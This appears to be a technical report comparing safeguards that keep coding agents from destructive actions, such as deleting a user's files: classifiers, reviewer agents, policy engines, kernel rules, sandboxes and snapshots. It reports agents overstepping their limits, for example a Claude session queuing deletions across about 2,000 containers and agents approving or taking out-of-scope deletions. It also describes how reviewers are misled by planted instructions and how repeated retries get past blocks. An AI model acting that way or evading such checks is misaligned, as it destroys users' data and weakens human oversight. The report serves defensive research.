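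Dangerous actions are rare, so even a false-positive rate of 0.4% can make most blocks false alarms. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then 10,000 actions include 10 dangerous ones, and the classifier blocks about 8 of them. It also blocks about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six are false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective. False alarms alone could produce the same figure if a typical session contained about 26 reviewed actions.

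By August 2026, Anthropic had more evidence in the classifier's favour, including the study with 1,053 testers. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of manually approved ones. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

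Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic saw some of the successful attacks and improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a project was public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. However, the attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% for honest overeagerness.

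Anthropic also describes a long session from its own use in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex has a similar system, but it reviews far fewer actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a reviewer agent handles only requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked website or editing files outside the permitted folders. If Ana's receipts are in a folder where Codex may write, Codex can delete them without review, whereas Claude Code would send the same `rm` command to its classifier. The sandbox does, however, limit what an unreviewed Codex command can affect.

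The reviewer also gets information that Anthropic withholds. It sees Codex's messages to the user and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, such as looking up where `$HOME` points before approving a deletion, although OpenAI notes that it rarely does. The extra material also makes a misleading argument or planted instruction more likely to reach the reviewer. In testing, Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which Auto-review was misled into approving commands.

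According to OpenAI, Auto-review can approve a low-risk action by itself, or a high-risk one if the user has authorised it clearly enough. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, 720 actions reached the reviewer and it denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

In a separate test, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved. Some users probably approved requests without reading them, so agreeing with users isn't always correct. Auto-review also denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases, including irreversible operations. Its 9.7% miss rate is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but the cases were synthetic, and Trębacz and colleagues give no sample size.

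OpenAI instructs the Codex agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround after a denial. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

The GPT-5.6 deletions of July 2026 are weak evidence of how well this approach works, because they happened most often with Auto-review turned off, according to the OpenAI statement that Willison reproduced.

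In a direct comparison that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each agent. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of the gap probably comes from the agents themselves, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models even without a classifier. Auto-review may have mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded against it in Full Access mode, but that mode removes the sandbox as well as Auto-review.

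### When nobody has stated the limit

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, removing old files or cleaning up branches. Each task had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change. The researchers recorded the reviewing models' decisions, then resubmitted the same actions with those limits written into the request.

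| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

When given the original requests, no reviewer blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The test was nearly unanswerable because, for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets (numbered work items), but the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files. A person with the same information would also have had to guess. The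 high miss rates therefore show how reviewers perform when users leave out an important limit, and don't measure how often reviewers fail in ordinary work.

Switching to a stronger reviewing model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code counts as a block.

Stating the limits helped much more, and it also changed what the agents did. When the agents repeated all the tasks with an added sentence stating the limits, such as that they could use only files "owned by alex", none proposed an out-of-scope action. Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. Ana's instructions would sometimes omit a folder she had forgotten.

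Yang and colleagues also found that a reviewing model can miss more violations when it doesn't see tool output. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in an earlier listing. They gave nine models the stated limits and asked them to judge such commands. The models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without tool output and 4% with it. Anthropic had found that adding the agent's explanations and tool output made its classifier worse, but it didn't report a test with the limits spelled out. Yang and colleagues didn't plant hostile instructions in the output. Neither result shows whether a reviewer should see tool output when it is needed to judge a command but may also contain hostile instructions.

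Codex's reviewer sometimes approved an action that it had identified as unauthorised by the user. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium-risk. Most of its explanations mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Approving a deletion for these reasons is dangerous if the reviewer is wrong about whether a backup exists.

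### Unpredictable decisions and lost limits

A classifier can also make different decisions about the same case. Yang and colleagues recorded three sets of decisions by Claude Code's default classifier on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16. Ana couldn't test a classifier on a command once and rely on the result, as she could with a fixed rule. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to provide "deterministic guarantees", and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

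Inconsistency matters more when an agent keeps trying. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier has access to the earlier ones, but the calculation helps explain why both companies limit repeated blocks.

Denylists are more consistent than a classifier, but they miss the same commands every time. A classifier that stops most overeager actions will catch many that Ana would not have thought to list. Its unpredictability is therefore a stronger objection to using it alone than to adding it to fixed rules.

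Another weakness is that Claude Code can drop limits users state in conversation when it shortens a long session. If Ana writes "Don't delete any photos until I've made a backup" in the morning, the classifier may no longer have that message in the afternoon, while she assumes the limit still applies. If she put the sentence in `CLAUDE.md`, which the classifier reads along with the conversation, the limit would outlast the original message, but the classifier could still misapply it. A deny rule for `rm` would stay in force all day, but it would also stop the agent from clearing the cache, and it wouldn't block a script that deleted the photos.

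## Policies written as programs

A policy engine is a separate program that checks each tool call against rules in a formal language. It returns the same decision for the same call after the same history, whereas a classifier can allow a command in one run and block it in the next. A denylist is also predictable, but a policy can refer to a tool's individual arguments, the user's task and what the agent did earlier.

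Companies already offer such engines. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a gateway that checks agents' tool calls against rules written in a language called Cedar, which evaluates each request separately. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also depend on the agent's earlier calls, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

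### One rule and three calls

Suppose Ana wants her agent to delete only files that it created in the current session, such as test images. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language in which her rule could look like this:

```
rule @delete_own_files
trigger delete_file
check !created_this_session
enforce stop
end
```

The `trigger` line names the tool call that activates the rule. The `check` line gives the condition, where `!` means "not". The `enforce` line gives the response, which could instead be asking the user. `created_this_session` is a short Python function that someone has to write separately. It searches the session's earlier calls for one that created a file at the same path.

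| Proposed call | What the engine finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_file("/home/ana/shop/test-1.png")` | The agent created this file ten minutes ago | Runs |
| `delete_file("/home/ana/shop/old-scans/march.png")` | No earlier call created this file | Stopped |
| `run_shell("python tidy.py")` | The call doesn't use `delete_file`, so the rule doesn't apply | Runs |

The third call, which runs `tidy.py` through the shell, could delete anything. AgentSpec acts only when a rule's trigger matches, so Ana needs another rule for the shell. Some other engines block every call that no rule allows, so they would stop `tidy.py` even if it were harmless.

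The Python function also has to be correct. If it treats overwriting a file as creating it, the agent could save a smaller version of `march.png` over the original and later delete it as a file it created.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an engine that keeps a small record for each task and updates it after every step, so it doesn't have to reread the whole session for each check. The record might contain the number of steps so far and whether anyone has given approval. For Ana's rule, it would be a list of the files the agent has created.

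Her rule would stop an agent from deleting a whole drive through `delete_file`. But it would also stop the agent from clearing a cache that her build tool filled yesterday, even if she had just asked it to.

### What the first systems showed

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, using rules they wrote by hand. They report that it prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. In their detailed results, the agent wrote code in 422 cases and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Excluding two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault, the share was 91%. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

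The test provides no evidence about deletion, because the agent itself refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files. It does show that checking rules is fast. Evaluating a rule's conditions took about 3 milliseconds, while the agent took 25 seconds on average to finish a task.

A fixed rule can't fit every task, as Ana's cache shows. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed writing a new policy for each request in *Contextual Agent Security*. A language model drafts the policy from the request and from information the developer trusts, such as folder names, and ordinary code enforces it. One of their examples limits `rm` to paths under `/tmp` while the agent organises files.

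They compared per-task policies with fixed policies on 20 file and email tasks. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, 12.0 under the per-task policies, and none under a policy that banned all changes. Only the per-task policies both allowed useful work and stopped the agent from forwarding emails when the task didn't call for it. The trial was small, and its designers wrote the tasks themselves.

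A policy written at the start can also become outdated. If a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, nobody knows which tools it needs until it has read the email. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model revise the policy as the agent works. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then compares the two versions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

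*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any revision that would allow a new call needs approval, which was the case for 6% of revisions in their tests.

On AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The system approved every revision automatically in that test, so the result reflects how well the model wrote the rules without the added protection of the approval step. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded.

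*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on a correct and complete policy, and that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the model to loosen that policy. The solver would detect this, but someone would still have to reject the change.

### Sapien: a policy written before the agent starts

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by giving the policy-writing model only the user's request and the tool documentation before the agent starts. An instruction planted in a file or email therefore can't influence the initial policy.

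Sapien's policies describe permitted sequences of calls. If Ana asks her agent to delete the images listed in `unused.txt`, the policy could be:

```
read_file(path="unused.txt")@names
  . delete_file(path=PREDICATE(is_listed))*
```

The dot means "then", and the asterisk means "any number of times". `@names` saves the first call and its result under that name. `is_listed`, a Python function also written by the model, checks whether a path appears in the saved result. The engine blocks a deletion if the agent hasn't read the list yet or if the image isn't on it. The model writes the policy before the file names are available, but it can specify where they must come from.

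Code can't check some conditions, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document. A policy can send a narrow yes-or-no question like this to another model. The other parts of the policy still apply, so a wrong "yes" can't permit a call that they forbid. For a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", part of the policy is left blank until the agent has fetched the list, and the model then fills it in. The protection therefore depends on whether the list can be trusted.

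Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with an unrestricted agent and with a simpler per-task policy that only lists permitted tools. They used 97 short tasks from AgentDojo and 108 longer ones from Toolathlon that involve files and programs such as GitHub. To test security, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

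| Measure | No policy | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out, AgentDojo (949) | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Attacks ruled out, Toolathlon (212) | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Average time per task, AgentDojo | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Average time per task, Toolathlon | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The ranges cover four models, while the Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The simpler policy did badly on Toolathlon because the attacks there used tools that the tasks also needed. For instance, an agent allowed to write one file could write to any other.

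This test is stricter than planting instructions and counting how often an agent follows them, because the policy isn't credited when the agent would have ignored the instructions anyway. The test is also relevant to mistakes the agent makes without an attacker, since the engine blocks a forbidden call whatever caused it. But the researchers chose goals that an attacker might have, so the percentages don't show how many ordinary mistakes Sapien would stop.

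The agents lost little of their usefulness. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy. On Toolathlon, their success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's.

The main drawback was the added time. Toolathlon tasks took 24% longer, mostly because the model spent an average of 148 seconds writing each policy. Checking a call against the fixed rules took less than a millisecond. On the short AgentDojo tasks, writing the policy took about two-thirds of the total time, a long delay for a request like "clear the project cache".

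### Tether: rules that follow the data

Tether uses one set of rules for all tasks, with settings for each task. To work out what a command does, it runs the command in a temporary layer over the filesystem, records the requests the command makes to the kernel, and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as "copy", "delete" and "upload". It keeps the changes only if the policy permits them.

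Each file has a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and a copy takes on the label of the original. The table adapts an example from *Tether* to Ana's shop. She lets the agent upload a status report but wants to keep `customers.csv` private.

| Action | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allow |
| Copy `customers.csv` over `report.txt` | Sensitive | Allow |
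| Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Deny |

The agent uses the same command for both uploads, so a rule that looked only at the command would have to treat them alike. Tether also keeps a label *T* for the information the agent has seen. When the agent reads a resource *r* with the label *σ*(*r*), the engine updates *T* to

*T* ⊔ *σ*(*r*),

where ⊔ gives the stricter of two confidentiality labels. Anything the agent writes afterwards carries at least that label. This can be too cautious, since the agent may write something unrelated to what it read.

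The policy is called "verified" because its developers proved seven guarantees about it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One guarantee is that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can change or delete a protected system file, apart from listed exceptions. The proofs cover the 11 kinds of action but not the translation of real commands into those actions. If Tether fails to detect a deletion, the proofs don't cover it, so the developers also tested the translation with randomly generated sequences of file operations.

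The evaluation of Tether replayed recorded sessions from two collections of system administration and programming tasks. It also ran an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode on the same sessions, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added as text.

| Monitor | Harmful sessions caught (of 344) | Harmless sessions flagged (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
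| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only sessions in which Tether could model every action, which excludes those with background processes or database queries. Among the excluded sessions that could be replayed, Tether could at least block many when they started such a process or contacted a database. But 28.2% in one collection and 22.1% in the other required judging content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious, which no engine of this kind can do.

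The developers also refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions and correcting rules that blocked too much, so the 4.7% may be lower than it would be on new work. Auto mode's default rules were not tuned this way.

The agents' actions were recorded in advance, so the test can't measure how many tasks an agent would fail with Tether switched on. *Tether* reports that tracing the commands slowed the experiments significantly but gives no figure.

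The deletion rule, which matters most for Ana, protects the paths on a list, such as `/etc/passwd` and the programs in `/usr/bin`. The policy allows whatever its rules don't deny, so her photographs would be safe from deletion only if someone added them to the list.

### Typed tools and the general shell

A typed tool does one thing and takes named arguments with fixed meanings, such as `delete_file(path)`, whereas a shell tool takes a string that can express almost any operation. *Tether* illustrates the difference by writing the same rule twice in Dogwood. The rule has to stop an agent from uploading a copy it made of a sensitive file.

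With a typed copying tool, the engine's log has separate entries for the source and the destination, so the rule can check whether the agent earlier copied the sensitive file to the file it now wants to upload. With a shell tool, the log has only the text of each command. Dogwood can compare an earlier command only with an exact string or with a wildcard that matches any command, so the rule has to quote the full copying command and misses copies made with a differently worded one.

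Typed tools don't solve everything. If the agent copies the file to a temporary location first, the rule needs a second pattern for two copies in a row. With *m* tools that can copy data and chains of up to *k* copies, the author has to write

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

patterns. Three tools and three copies already require 39. Tether needs only one rule for this, because the label stays with the data.

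Deletion is simpler to check because a single call causes the damage. When an agent calls `delete_file("/home/ana")`, the policy engine can compare the path directly with the protected ones. For a shell command such as `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, it first has to work out which files the command would delete. The tool's developer can also make `delete_file` accept only one file at a time, or have it move files to the recycle bin instead of erasing them.

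Formal rules lose much of their advantage when they are used to evaluate a shell command or a program from its text. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could detect deletion by checking whether the agent's code contains a command such as `rm`. This check is a denylist within the policy and has the same gaps as other denylists.

Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien works best with narrow tools. In the Toolathlon test, they removed every agent's general tool for running Python and required Sapien's policies to restrict terminal commands. The 64.6% figure therefore doesn't apply to agents with an unrestricted shell, which most coding agents have.

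*ActPlane* (2026) argues that the operating system needs to enforce many rules about the order of events or the flow of data, because checks on tool calls can't access the information those rules depend on. Ana could still give her agent a typed tool for deletion, but it would protect her only if the agent couldn't delete the same files through the shell.

### Who writes the policy

Experts can write policies by hand, but this is slow. *Tether* mentions that practical policies for SELinux, a system that restricts programs on Linux, took about five years to develop. A model can draft policies instead. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes drafting them from an organisation's plain-language requirements.

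Some sentences have no formal equivalent, and a model might invent one anyway. *VIGIL* (2026) instructs its model to mark a rule as "Unsupported" if the available actions and conditions can't express it. "Don't delete anything I'd miss" would probably be marked this way, and Ana would at least know that the engine wasn't enforcing it. *ActPlane* proposes that the agent write rules too, because the agent knows the project, but doesn't let those rules weaken any set by a higher authority.

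Models write some rules too narrowly and others too broadly. OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87% of risky code, but a rule about deleting important configuration files might cover only the files in the examples o1 was given. Some of Sapien's policies let an agent write anywhere in a folder when they could have named the exact file. Imprecise rules like this accounted for 16% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out on Toolathlon. Most of the other attacks it missed depended on the meaning of text, which a fixed check can't assess.

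Other policies were too strict. One of Sapien's policies required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". o1 turned a rule against unsafe pouring by a simulated robot into a ban on all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.

Sapien reports the failed condition to the agent, and on Toolathlon the agent got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, where there was often no other way to do the task, 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. A policy that is too loose is harder to notice. Users would have to read the generated code to catch the problem before it does damage, and few will do that for a routine request.

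Even an accurate policy can't correct a flawed request. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien has no basis for refusing if a user asks to delete the wrong file, and that a vague request produces a broad policy. They suggest a separate confirmation step for actions that can't be undone.

Ana could also combine a few fixed rules with the generated ones. In Progent, a general policy applies to every task, and a per-task policy can't allow anything that the general one forbids. She could write one general rule against deleting `orders.db`. If a per-task policy were badly drafted, she might still lose an image or have a task fail, but the policy couldn't permit a call to delete the orders through any tool whose arguments the engine can read.

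## Operating-system limits and recoverable deletion

A policy engine can check the path in `delete_file("/home/ana")`, but it can't detect a deletion inside a script that the shell starts. The kernel can, because every ordinary program has to go through it to remove a file. A kernel limit therefore applies to an action's effect, and whoever writes the limit doesn't have to know which commands produce that effect. Such a limit can still permit the wrong deletion, and then the user needs a way to get the files back.

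### One check for every program

Only a few system calls (requests to the kernel, such as `unlink`) remove files, so a rule about deletion can be short. But an agent can also destroy Ana's orders by overwriting `orders.db`, so a rule to protect the file has to cover writing as well. Most sandboxes treat deletion as a kind of writing and limit the two together.

In computer security, a reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every access before it happens. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson required that programs be unable to bypass or alter the monitor, and that it be small enough to test thoroughly. Programs can bypass a denylist in the harness because it checks only the command the model proposes, not what the command does after it starts.

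### The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code

Both companies use limits that the operating system provides. On macOS, Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, a built-in framework that restricts what a program can do. On Linux, they use bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the filesystem, and can add seccomp, which filters system calls. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) describes an earlier Linux version of Codex's sandbox that used seccomp with Landlock, a kernel feature for limiting file access. The same limits apply to any program that a sandboxed command starts.

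The table compares the settings in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, with those that Anthropic documented in October.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No |
| Works directly on Windows | Yes | No |
| Where commands can write | The workspace, including temporary directories such as `/tmp` | The working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user adds |
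| Project's Git history | Read-only | Writable, except for some settings and scripts |
| Network | Off | Only approved hosts |

Because of this difference in the treatment of Git, Ana could recover work from her saved history even if Codex deleted everything it could in her shop folder. But saving new work to that history also requires writing to `.git`, so Codex has to ask first. For folders without version control, OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode.

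Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's file-editing tools follow the permission rules instead. Because the sandbox limits what commands can do, users can let sandboxed commands run without prompts, although deny rules and the checks on critical paths still apply.

Claude Code can also run commands outside the sandbox when a user might not expect it. By default, it does so if the sandbox can't start. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Manual mode requires the user's approval for the retry and auto mode requires the classifier's, but a matching allow rule approves it automatically. If Ana has allowed `npm test`, her tests can therefore run with her full rights. Anthropic provides settings that turn off the retry and stop Claude Code from starting without a working sandbox.

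### Building a sandbox for Windows

In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, so users had to approve nearly every command or give it full access. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains why OpenAI didn't use Windows' existing tools. AppContainer suits applications whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's are not. Windows Sandbox opens a separate, disposable desktop, but Codex has to work on the user's real files. Marking the project folder as less trusted would have let other low-trust programs write to it too.

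OpenAI instead created an extra identity for the sandbox and gave it permission to write only in the workspace. Windows then makes two checks before a sandboxed command can change a file. In the first version, a write went ahead only if

(Ana's account may write) ∧ (the sandbox's identity may write).

If Ana's project is in `D:\work\shop`, the checks give these results.

| Target | Ana's account | Sandbox's identity | Deletion |
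|---|---|---|---|
| `D:\work\shop\cache` | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| `D:\work\shop\.git` | Yes | No | Fails |
| `D:\photos` | Yes | No | Fails |
| `C:\Windows` | No | No | Fails |

If an agent in this sandbox ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, the command that erased the photographer's drive, Windows would block it from deleting Ana's photographs. The command could still delete the shop's files, except those in the protected folders.

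The first version blocked network access weakly, by changing settings that many programs check before connecting but some harmless programs ignore. Windows Firewall could block traffic more reliably, but OpenAI couldn't write a rule that applied to the agent's commands without also affecting Ana's own programs. Codex now runs the commands under one of two new user accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Setting this up requires administrator rights. Codex also has to give the new accounts permission to read the user's files, because Windows normally keeps one user out of another's profile.

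### Separate machines and protected system files

Ana could get some of the same protection by running the whole agent under a second account that can write only to the shop's folder. A container, which is an isolated environment that shares the computer's kernel, also limits which files the agent can find. A virtual machine isolates the agent most strongly because it has its own kernel. Anthropic tells users who skip permission prompts to run those sessions in a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox around the whole Claude Code process. But the agent can still delete Ana's project files if she gives the virtual machine write access to the real folder.

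Operating systems also protect their own files. Since 2015, macOS has had System Integrity Protection, which stops even an administrator's programs from changing core system directories. Since Vista, Windows has normally let only a special installer service replace protected system files. These protections help keep a computer working after a mistake, but they don't cover personal files. In Mike Wolak's case, ordinary file permissions likewise saved only the system directories.

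### ActPlane: project rules in the kernel

A sandbox sets one boundary for a session, but many projects have rules that depend on the order of events, such as "run tests before committing". *ActPlane* examined instruction files from 64 popular projects and found 1,361 policies, of which 16% required a record of earlier actions. Only about a quarter of the policies that concerned observable actions named everything needed to enforce them. Enforcing the rest required details from the project or the task, such as which command runs the tests.

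ActPlane, which runs on Linux, lets an agent fill in these details and write a short rule. For Ana's orders, it could be:

```
rule keep-orders:
  block unlink "/home/ana/shop/orders.db" if AGENT
  because "Move old orders to the archive instead."
```

`AGENT` covers the agent and all the programs it starts. ActPlane turns the rule into a check that runs in the kernel through eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small programs into the kernel. The kernel blocks the deletion before it happens, and the harness passes the reason to the model. A rule can use `kill` instead of `block`, but `kill` stops the program after the operation, which is too late to save a file.

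One project in the study has a similar rule for a folder that connects to cloud storage. Deleting a file there also deletes the cloud copy, so a rule on the local computer can protect remote data that the agent reaches through a folder.

The main test used 38 rules and 190 simulated coding sessions, and the agent broke a rule in 114 of them. A violation counted as corrected only if the system caught it and the agent then complied.

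| System | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant sessions disrupted (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| A model reviewing each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| ActPlane, without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

Most of the advantage came from catching violations inside scripts and other programs, which checks on tool calls often missed. The explanations also mattered a lot, because an agent that received only a generic error rarely changed its approach. *ActPlane* attributes 17 of the 18 disruptions to rules that were too broad. But there was only one disruption without explanations, so the explanations may also have misled some agents that were doing nothing wrong.

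In a test of 361 workplace tasks, 106 ended in unsafe behaviour without ActPlane. ActPlane prevented 78 of those cases (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The test tasks explicitly asked for something that couldn't be done without a harmful side effect, so a model writing rules from the request could often name what to block. The 74% may not carry over to accidents, because a user who asks an agent to clear a cache doesn't mention the home directory that the agent then deletes by mistake.

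With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent session and 6.5% to that of a Linux kernel build, a much heavier workload. With 100 rules, the increase stayed below 8.4%. No rule blocked anything in these tests, so the figures don't include the time agents spend responding to a blocked action.

### AgentBouncer: judging each request against the task

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) waits until a program makes a system call before deciding whether to allow it. The kernel pauses calls that involve files, networks or other programs and passes them to a separate process. That process first looks for a standing permission or an earlier decision from the same session. If it finds neither, a language model judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. The model must deny an unsafe request even if the task requires it. Requests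 that seem less necessary require greater certainty that they are safe.

For example, Ana might ask an agent to clear her cache, and the agent might run `python tidy.py`. AgentBouncer can let the script delete cached images, which fits the task, and refuse a request to delete a holiday photograph without stopping the script. A classifier that reads only the command has to allow or block the whole script.

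On average, an ordinary coding task produced 28,167 decisions, but only 7.8 of them reached the model. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every request to the model would have taken 25.5 hours per task.

They tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks hidden in coding tasks, and on 85 tasks without an attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
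| AgentSpec, with fixed rules for tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| AgentSentinel, which reacts after an event | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer with fixed permissions only | 0% | 8.2% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |

The fixed permissions stopped every attack but also blocked useful work, because the agent could not write its changes to files. AgentSentinel identified some attacks and ended the program responsible, but in 24 cases the full damage had already happened.

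AgentBouncer increased the average time for an ordinary task from 60 to 108 seconds and raised model costs by 38%, or about a third of a cent. It denied at least one request in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result, because many programs can continue after a denial.

All the attacks were deliberate, so the results don't show how often AgentBouncer would catch a mistake. It could miss some because of a shortcut. When the model allows a change to one file, it can also permit writing and deleting throughout the folder if it judges everything there equally safe. If it did this after approving an edit in `/home/ana/shop`, AgentBouncer wouldn't review a later deletion of the receipts there.

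### What the limits leave exposed

Most sandboxes leave the agent's own project exposed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 207 reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks. Of the reports where the location of the harm was known, 42% involved files outside the project, and the rest involved only the project. The reports aren't a random sample, but they suggest that a sandbox around the project would still allow much of the damage.

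Remote data is harder to protect, because the local kernel can block a connection to a server but not a deletion on that server. Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy, a program that checks the name of each host. If Ana allows the address of her cloud storage, the agent can delete files there as well as download them. AgentBouncer's proxy also reads the requests inside encrypted web traffic, so it can distinguish a download from a deletion. The operations that ActPlane missed included changes to a database inside another service.

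The most reliable way to limit the damage an agent can do to remote systems is to restrict its login's permissions. Ana could give the agent a database account that can read orders but not delete them. OpenAI removes secrets from Codex's cloud environment after setup, before the agent starts work. Claude Code's local sandbox, however, lets commands read credential files by default, so a script could find and use a more powerful login unless Ana blocks access to those files.

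Users also turn sandboxes off. Of the 290 reports in the wider collection, 41 involved a sandbox that was unsuitable for the work, for example because it blocked tests or a build. Harnesses often offer to rerun a failed command without the sandbox, and repeated offers push some users to disable it entirely. One of the Codex users who lost files from a D: drive had removed the limits for a similar reason. Allowing writes to one more folder is a narrower solution, but it doesn't always work, because most database clients can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests running commands that need the database outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full rights.

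### Snapshots and undo

If every check fails, the user can still recover the files from a copy that the agent hasn't damaged. Among the reports with a known outcome, 31% of the losses were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 40% were at least partly permanent.

A snapshot records the state of a filesystem at one moment. Copying every file would be slow, so many systems use copy-on-write, which shares unchanged data between the snapshot and the current files and stores only later changes separately. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares how long different methods take.

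| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the folder | 100 ms–10 s | 100 ms–10 s |
| Separate Git working copy | 100 ms–1 s | 100 ms–1 s |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot, two Linux systems | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox also restores the memory of running programs, which the other three methods don't. Dong and colleagues built it to train agents and let them try several solutions, not to recover users' documents. But its speed suggests a harness could save the state before every action without a noticeable delay. In another test, *Aegis OS* (2026) restored 200 damaged code files in about 9 milliseconds.

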